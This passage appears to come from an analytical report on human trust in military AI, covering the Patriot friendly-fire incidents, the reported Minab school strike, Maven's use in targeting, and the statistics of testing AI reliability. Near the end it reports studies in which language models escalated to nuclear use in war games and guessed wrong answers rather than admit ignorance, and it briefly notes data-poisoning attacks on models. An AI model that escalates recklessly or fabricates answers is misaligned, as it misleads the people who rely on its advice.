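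### The Patriots in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and it can either fire automatically or recommend that the crew fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, the rules for this classification were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They also had no link to their battalion headquarters, which could have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

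The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

Ten days later, another battery's software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18.

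In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reported that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, at least eight of them successfully. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

This is the base-rate problem again. With three million opportunities, software that misidentifies an aircraft once in a million will do so about three times. Patriots fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their targets were friendly even though the software almost never made this mistake.

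The task force found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. That approach might suit a war with heavy missile attacks, but in this war nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the crews' part in the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he traces the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but the Army neither fixed it properly nor taught crews about it. The Army had automated Patriot without working out what its human supervisors would need to do, which Parasuraman and Riley would call abuse.

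Hawley also argues that automation increases the skill a crew needs, because it takes experience to recognise a classification that is plausible but wrong. Yet crews spent much of their training on routine drills. Requiring a human to approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado, because humans approved the shot that hit it.

The crew that shot down the aircraft trusted their software, as many planners want crews to, but they also needed to know when the software was likely to be wrong.

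### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while children were inside. A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026).

Sources disagree about how many people died. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and the Associated Press gives Airwars' range as 157 to 168. In April, the local prosecutor announced 156 deaths, including an unborn child, down from an earlier figure of 168. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats the Iranian authorities' early figure of at least 175. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard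 review of intelligence tied to strike*. Airwars' figure is the best supported because it is based on names that its researchers checked against independent sources.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school building a military target years after a fence had separated it from the naval base it was once part of. Officers at US Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

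In July, 25 senators summarised press reports about the inquiry in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). According to those reports, an analyst recorded in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but no one updated the database.

At least two intelligence databases have also never been linked to the official one, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

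The target-development software also contained warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking, according to CNN reporting cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed these warnings, and two said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

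Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the human reviewers who normally check targets in the last day or two before a strike would have had "little reason to doubt" this one, given outdated information and no comparison of old and new satellite photographs. If CNN's sources are right, the senior officers did have reason to doubt the target.

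Other safeguards were weak or missing. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional in the military, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it here. NPR (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection office by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command had only one person left working on reducing civilian casualties. Nobody has shown that the staff who were cut would have caught the error, though checking for schools is the sort of work they did.

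### What part AI played

The first reports largely cleared AI of blame. Investigators had considered whether an AI model caused the error, but officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have done so. They said Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped Maven and other software identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, because the base had probably been on a target list compiled over decades.

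In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the inquiry had named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in a newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and says that Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

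Erfan's headline goes too far, because the same officials also blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was possible, though it doesn't prove that the old version was defective.

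The March and September accounts are compatible. The wrong label was already in the database, and none of these reports describes an AI model classifying the school as military from pictures. AI could still have contributed if people skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it. That would be an error of omission like those in Skitka's experiment, except that her students relied on an aid for something it was designed to do, while some Central Command staff may have relied on a function that Maven didn't have.

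The evidence for this is still thin. It comes from anonymous officials, and it doesn't show how many staff held this belief or whether any of them would otherwise have checked the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI is part of a larger targeting system. That is fair, but "AI played a role" can then mean anything from choosing the building to speeding up the paperwork. Maven's wider role in the war is a separate question from what it did in this strike.

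### Would an explanation have helped?

If Maven had generated an explanation of why the building was on the strike list, it might have been that the building belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, that the navy was a priority and that a Tomahawk could reach it. Even if this explanation was faithful to the software's reasoning, a reviewer could have followed every step without finding the mistake, because the mistake was in the record that the reasoning started from.

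The reviewer would have learned more from a line showing when someone last confirmed the record and from what source. The images were seven years old, according to The Decoder. A link to the analyst's remark, which gave the correct answer, would have been even better.

Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, says that targeting platforms of this type can already flag the age of data and prompt users to check it against newer images. She argues that failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

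But the reported warnings were about the age of the data, and senior officers bypassed them. They may have done so because such warnings are usually false alarms. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have old records, and six of those 600 are no longer military. If the software puts a warning on all 600, only one warning in a hundred will point to a real error, and officers in a hurry may well stop reading them.

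Ignoring the warnings would still be a bad decision, because the effort of checking is small compared with the harm of bombing a school. If each check took half an hour, 50 analysts could go through all 600 targets in six hours, and the senators' letter says the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Analysts could use the age of the records to decide which targets to check, starting with any that have a remark like the one from 2019.

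Showing the age of the data would not have helped in the other two cases, where the data was seconds old. The Vincennes crew needed to see at a glance that the aircraft was climbing. The Patriot crew might have benefited from an explanation of why the system had classified the Tornado as a missile. If the screen had shown that the Tornado matched a rule written to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world, an experienced operator might have doubted the classification, though a novice with a minute to decide probably wouldn't have.

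Greater trust in the software would not have prevented the Patriot losses or the strike on Minab either. It would have made the Patriot crews even more ready to fire, and it could not have corrected the target database.

### What inquiries can't show

A good inquiry can establish how an accident happened. Fogarty could compare recordings with what people remembered, second by second, which no survey can do. But inquiries can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody investigates the thousands of times when people relied on a system and were right. The Defense Science Board partly avoided this problem by counting sorties as well as losses. Doing the same for Minab would require knowing how many of the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day had outdated records, and how many of those records were wrong.

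Investigators also know which piece of information turned out to matter. The 2019 remark looks decisive now, but analysts may have written thousands of others that never proved important. Hindsight doesn't explain everything, though, because the warnings in the target software came before the strike, and a scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school, according to Albergotti.

Governments also decide what the public learns. American officials took several years to acknowledge that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The Minab investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the findings would not be published until after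 the 3 November elections at the earliest.

Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, which fits the leaked findings that the school building was itself the target because of the old label. The mission's findings on blame were harsher than the leaked ones. According to Crust News, the mission said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

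Central Command also shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid the same mistake. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review.

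## Records of use in war

In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that it had more than 100,000 by September. Adoption on this scale suggests that distrust is not the main thing keeping officers from AI decision support. But people use software for many reasons besides trust, and the wartime record gives some idea of them.

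### How Maven spread

When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, intelligence analysts could spend 16 hours a day watching drone video for small signs of a threat. The project's engineers trained image-recognition models to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

Stanley says the models worked, but analysts still had to switch between eight screens and put their findings into PowerPoint slides. The Maven team then sent engineers to work alongside military units and built software around the way those units made decisions. If he is right, awkward software held Maven back more than distrust did.

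Stanley was making the case for his own office, though, and the early models seem to have been poor. Their accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions was below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which is cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

Commanders used Maven on operations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

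Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but it couldn't tell the commander who was inside.

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them. The military later acknowledged killing one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) names him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the strike, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the chief technology officer had described.

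A military that doesn't record which strikes used AI can't compare them with the strikes that didn't, so it can't find out from its own operations whether people rely on the software too much.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps refined the Maven software in its exercises. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a targeting team of 20 using Maven at the corps's base had outperformed the 2,000-person cell used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His agency had taken over Project Maven, so he had an interest in its success.

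Airwars gives no data for the comparison and doesn't define performance. A team that lists more targets per hour has done better only if the targets are correct. An exercise also leaves out much of the confusion of an invasion, and networks and satellite imagery have improved since 2003 for reasons unrelated to Maven. The 20 people presumably don't include the engineers who maintain the software or the analysts elsewhere who fill its databases.

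Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. At that rate, a staff of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, and a staff of 2,000 would have two hours. The larger staff presumably spent some of its time checking, and comparing only output treats that time as waste.

### The war with Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Maven could match weapons to targets, list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce new lists within minutes of processing damage reports.

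Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling the strikes and cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in his testimony, he says the time to coordinate targeting fell from weeks to hours, so the two figures may refer to different steps.

He told Congress that the question was no longer whether such warfare works but how to extend it to more than three million users. He gave no error rate. The count of 13,000 targets struck can't be used as a measure of accuracy, because it presumably includes the school at Minab.

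### What a user count measures

In 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five commands, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). The Pentagon is now making Maven a programme of record, which gives the software a lasting place in the defence budget. The Marine Corps widened its access under a licence that took effect on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Use grew as licences and funding became available, so many of the new users probably lacked access before, regardless of their opinion of the software.

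The totals are a poor measure of how much Maven is used for targeting. According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, so an officer who looks up fuel stocks is counted the same as one who approves a strike.

GenAI.mil, the department's platform for advanced AI models, had more than 1.2 million users by May. It had also deployed over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Stanley reports that more than 30,000 people had received training, or roughly one for every 40 users. He gives guidance on the law of armed conflict as one example of the agents' work. An untrained user could easily miss a mistake in such guidance when the text is fluent.

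Given these numbers, distrust probably doesn't keep most personnel from opening the software. But the numbers don't show how many recommendations personnel accept, and they may accept some without trusting them.

Military staff use these systems partly because they are ordered to. The January 2026 memorandum made using AI a condition of funding for some exercises. When a commander works from Maven's map, the staff have to keep it up to date, and a captain who doubts the software can hardly brief from a different one. Stanley says Maven's users range from forward-deployed operators to the president.

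A fast tempo can leave officers too little time to check targets. If an officer wants an hour to check a target but has two minutes, and the commander wants 300 targets by morning, the officer can either approve what the software proposes or fall behind. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" under these conditions.

Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This saves analysts a great deal of work, but it may also make it harder for them to check records. An analyst who doubted a record could once compare it with another system. If everyone now works from one program, a second check may draw on the same record as the first.

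Use can also stop without a loss of trust. Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, but its developer, Anthropic, refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), and soon signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". Klare wrote in May that the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from serving the military. Yet Airwars cited reports in March that US forces were still using Claude widely against Iran. The operators evidently hadn't lost confidence in the model, but a dispute over the terms of supply threatened their access to it.

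### Twenty seconds for a name

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known case of apparent overreliance. A system called the Gospel produced potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars. Another system, Lavender, scored people by their apparent links to Hamas and at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets. An Israeli intelligence source said they spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing to the decision beyond a "stamp of approval".

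The Israeli military disputed this account when it appeared in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about whether ranking people by suspicion counts as identifying militants. The rules also don't show what analysts did, because an analyst could call a 20-second look an independent examination.

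Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the source spent only 20 seconds on each target. The source described approving dozens of targets a day. Sixty approvals at that pace take 20 minutes, and an eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each. The source may have had other duties, but may also have seen no point in looking longer.

Yuval Abraham's reporting for +972 Magazine, where the 20-second account first appeared, suggests why. His sources said that the military had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Commanders then approved its wider use, and staff were to treat its output much like an order. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

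If this is right, the commanders had an estimate of the error rate, about 10 per cent, and accepted it. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. Under the decision rule, striking on a name with a 90 per cent chance of being right makes sense only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive, even before counting harm to anyone nearby. Someone who finds this appalling is objecting to how the commanders weighed lives, which better calibrated trust would not have changed.

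The experiment on Israeli personnel with a replica targeting system seems to point the other way, because participants approved fewer strikes on the machine's advice than on human advice. Shereshevsky, who helped to run it, argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer to AI in targeting without evidence that they do. There are several ways in which the experiment and the press reports could both be accurate:

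- Participants decided for themselves, while Lavender's operators may have had instructions to accept its output.
- An operator who approves dozens of names a day may stop looking after some weeks, long after an experiment would have ended.
- People can prefer human advice and still approve nearly everything a machine recommends.
- Commanders at war may tolerate more wrong strikes than participants would in a study.
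- The sources who spoke to journalists objected to what they had seen, and may have described the worst units or the worst weeks.

Instructions are the explanation with the most direct support, since Abraham's sources described them. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the experiment and telling half of the participants that their commander had approved the system's output. If the aversion disappeared in that half, questionnaires about trust would poorly predict what the same people do under orders.

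### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that Maven reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
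| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher average toll per strike.

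Chance could easily produce a change of this size in the share of harmful strikes, because there are so few cases. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

Maven may have contributed to both changes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But US policy changed at nearly the same time. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of contractors. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more deaths per strike even without Maven.

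Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information in these records, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so a change in how reports were collected could affect the comparison. The military's figures are no substitute, because in early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020).

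Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reply to anyone who claims it did. But this comparison could hardly have shown a benefit, because the totals would still have risen if Maven had prevented some mistakes while the new rules allowed many more dangerous strikes. Separating the two effects would require the military to release a list of strikes that shows where its staff used Maven and which rules applied.

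### Whether human approval is enough

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said a person's approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

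Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until militaries meet several conditions, including keeping the speed and scale of their systems within "the cognitive capacities of users".

The witnesses' warning is sound, because approval protects civilians only if the person giving it could find a reason to refuse, which seems unlikely at 20 seconds a name. But a fast pace of strikes doesn't by itself make proper review impossible. Spending an hour checking each of the 340 targets struck on an average day in Iran would take 43 people working eight-hour shifts, and the roughly 1,000 struck on the first day would take about 125. A military that once had 2,000 people in a targeting cell can provide that many. Mobile missile launchers may drive away within the hour, but analysts can check buildings before a war starts.

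The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Beyer, 2026), a House bill that also covers AI-enabled systems, would require commanders or operators to verify targets against a secondary source for the Act's first five years. This is a better safeguard than approval alone, because a second source can contradict the first. It would achieve little if both sources relied on the same outdated database entry.

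### More lawful targets

Even a careful review wouldn't solve the problem that Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider more serious. The law of war doesn't require armed forces to attack every lawful target. They often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike everything the law would let them. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that AI removes some of the limits on finding and striking targets, so armies come closer to doing all the damage the law allows.

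Shereshevsky gives the example of a human staff that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Suppose every target is correct and one civilian dies for every five strikes, a level of harm that is lawful in each case given the military advantage. Strikes on the human staff's targets would then kill 20 civilians in a year, and strikes on the AI system's would kill about 3,650. The law on proportionality compares harm and advantage for each attack separately, so it might not forbid any of them.

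Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and its force depends on what limits the number of strikes. If an army has plenty of missiles and too few targets, a longer target list means more destruction. If it has 50 targets and only five missiles, the longer list could reduce harm by letting the commander choose the five with the fewest civilians nearby. He also leaves open whether states in bitter urban wars would cause nearly as much destruction without the software.

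The two scholars explore several remedies, including presuming that a strike planned with AI is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, and allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rules could encourage a defender to hide more of its forces among civilians.

The argument is uncomfortable for planners who want more trust in these systems, because it holds even if neither the systems nor their users make mistakes. A more accurate target finder would deserve more trust, and officers who trusted it appropriately would approve more of its targets. The restraint that came from having too few targets would then weaken further.

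## Tests of the systems: how much reliability can be shown

Officers can match their trust to a system's reliability only if somebody has measured that reliability. The Pentagon's chief AI officer did not give Congress an error rate for Maven. A dependable figure showing that errors are rare would require a great many tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a mistake is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A detector that does get through them probably has an error rate below 1 per cent. More generally, the rule of three says that if a system has no failures in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the error rate is under 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1 per cent.

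Good systems often fail this kind of test. A detector with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. Testers can allow one mistake, but they then need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

The trials have to be independent, which rules out many of those that are easiest to run. Three hundred frames from one video of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300. The trials also have to match the claim, since testing a detector on 300 pictures of empty fields can show that it seldom raises false alarms but not how often it misses a tank.

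A unit might fight in five kinds of terrain, in clear or bad weather, against an enemy who does or doesn't use decoys. That makes 20 sets of conditions for one type of sensor, and a second type would make 40. If testers spread 300 error-free trials evenly over the 20 sets, each gets 15, and the true error rate in any one set could be as high as 18 per cent. To support the claim for every set, they need the full 300 trials in each.

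| Claim | One set of conditions | 20 sets | 20 sets, with a new model every 30 days, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% wrong | 300 trials | 6,000 | About 73,000 |
| Under 0.1% wrong | 3,000 trials | 60,000 | About 730,000 |

Whether this is feasible depends on what a trial involves. If an expert takes a minute to label an image, 6,000 images take 100 hours, which a small team can manage every month. If each trial is a staff exercise, the same claim requires 200 exercises a day.

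Using more suppliers requires more testing. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Eight models would need 48,000 trials every 30 days to support a claim of "under 1 per cent" in all 20 sets. By September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Tests of Anthropic's Claude provide little evidence about the models that replace it.

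To save the work of labelling new images, testers can run the old and new models on them and count how often the two disagree. Whenever the new model is wrong, either the old one is wrong too or the two disagree, so the new error rate can't exceed the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the old model is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time and the two disagree on 0.5 per cent of images, the new model is wrong less than 1.5 per cent of the time. This method is least useful when the new model is a big improvement, because the two will then disagree often.

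### When conditions change

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the test. Early Maven models reportedly fell below 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain, and no number of error-free trials in familiar terrain would have ruled that out. The think tank CNAS (2025) says that technical scores for AI-enabled and autonomous systems "may not correlate directly to operational performance". For example, a detector that does well on stored images can still fail in the field if a unit's video link keeps dropping.

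Wars are also rare, and each one differs from the last, so testers have little data from the conditions that matter most. They can fill the gaps with synthetic images, but these include only the kinds of camouflage their designers thought of. Even real combat footage often lacks reliable labels, because nobody went to the site to confirm what was there.

Sharing data between services is difficult. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the services label and store their data differently. A service that wants to check another's model against its own data may have to reformat the data first.

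Deception makes reliability harder to show than bad weather does, because the enemy chooses what the system will face. A type of decoy that makes up one in 10,000 of the objects in a test will probably not appear in 3,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers that it fools the detector can use it everywhere. Attackers can also corrupt the training data or craft inputs that mislead a model. According to Courtney, the US standards agency NIST accepts that attackers currently have more methods than defenders, and more powerful ones.

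A statistical bound therefore applies only to accidental failures. To test how the system holds up against attacks, testers need a team that tries to fool it, with enough time and the same information an enemy might have. If the team fails, the result is encouraging, but testers can't convert it into an error rate.

### When a confidence score is right on average

A confidence score is calibrated if the system is right as often as the score implies. The figures below are for an imaginary detector that raises 1,000 flags at each confidence level, 800 in open country and 200 near towns.

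| Confidence shown | Right, all flags | Right, open country | Right, near towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 70% |

Suppose a system's scores are perfectly calibrated overall, but every score near towns is 20 percentage points too high. The developer could honestly report an average calibration error of zero. If a commander acted on all 1,000 flags marked 90 per cent, 100 would be wrong, and 60 of those would be near towns, where a mistaken strike is likely to kill the most people.

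Testers can find the problem by checking each set of conditions separately, but they then again need a large number of flags. Measuring a 90 per cent success rate to within two points either way takes about 860 flags, and rates closer to 50 per cent take more. Measuring the success rate that precisely at all three confidence levels in 20 sets of conditions would take about 106,000 flags.

Calibration also isn't enough on its own, because officers need scores that separate tanks from tractors. If 2 per cent of objects are tanks, a detector that marked every object "2 per cent likely to be a tank" would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

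### Language models in a crisis

Testers can check a vehicle detector against photographs of known vehicles, but they have no set of correct answers for checking advice about a crisis. Researchers have instead studied which courses of action models tend to recommend and whether they give the same advice when asked the same question again.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in the individual actions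 they chose.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models the same questions repeatedly, and all five gave answers that differed in substance. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changed the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did.

An inconsistent model can't be very reliable if only one course of action is right. If it recommends a blockade in 60 runs out of 100 and negotiations in the other 40, it is wrong at least 40 per cent of the time. An officer who asks once sees only one answer and has no sign that the model often gives the other. Where both options are reasonable, the variation matters less, and a staff might want to see it.

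In 2025, Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on the 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All of them showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The advice can therefore change when the Pentagon replaces one supplier's models with another's.

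Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give way.

These results are alarming, but the models were playing leaders in a game about a nuclear crisis, whereas a decision-support system advises a person who can reject its advice. Researchers would also need people to play the same game to know whether the models were unusually aggressive. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, but the method is still useful because a headquarters can run any new model through the same scenarios before using it.

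### How often models guess

Leading models differ greatly in what they do when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions that models can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" excludes the questions a model answers correctly and measures how often it answers the rest wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

The firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

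A rate of 59 per cent means that a model guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the questions it can't answer correctly. The share of its answers that are wrong also depends on how many questions it can answer. Suppose two models can each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 30, so it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 times. About 20 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on 4 per cent and gives about one wrong answer, so fewer than 2 per cent of its answers are wrong. If the first model could answer 95 questions correctly and guessed at the same rate on the rest, only about 3 per cent of its answers would be wrong.

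The tendency to guess is most dangerous on subjects that a model's training data covers least. A headquarters needs many answers that were never in any training data, such as where an enemy battalion spent last night. Giving the model the relevant reports should help, but an army still needs to test what the model does when the reports don't contain the answer.

Kane and Chaudhry cite error rates of 27 to 85 per cent on short factual questions, but those come from a 2025 benchmark and are a poor guide to current models. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026) has the same problem. Perry, a US Air Force officer, proposes judging language models as commanders judge junior lieutenants, by their character, their competence and how well humans can control them. He weights published test scores to produce an overall assessment. The Air Force's university press accepted the paper in May 2025 but did not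 publish it until March 2026. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, officers should have stopped using the models it compares by then.

A weighted total can also hide a serious fault. A model that scores well on fairness and privacy may rank above one that makes up less information, though an intelligence officer would probably prefer the second.

### How the Pentagon tests AI

US military testing has two main parts. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, its intended users try it in realistic conditions. Congress created an independent office to oversee operational tests in 1983, after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle.

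The office's AI manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), addresses many of the problems above. It requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes cases unlike the training data. Programmes must plan how they will monitor a system after fielding and decide which changes will trigger new tests. Live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the model and poison its data.

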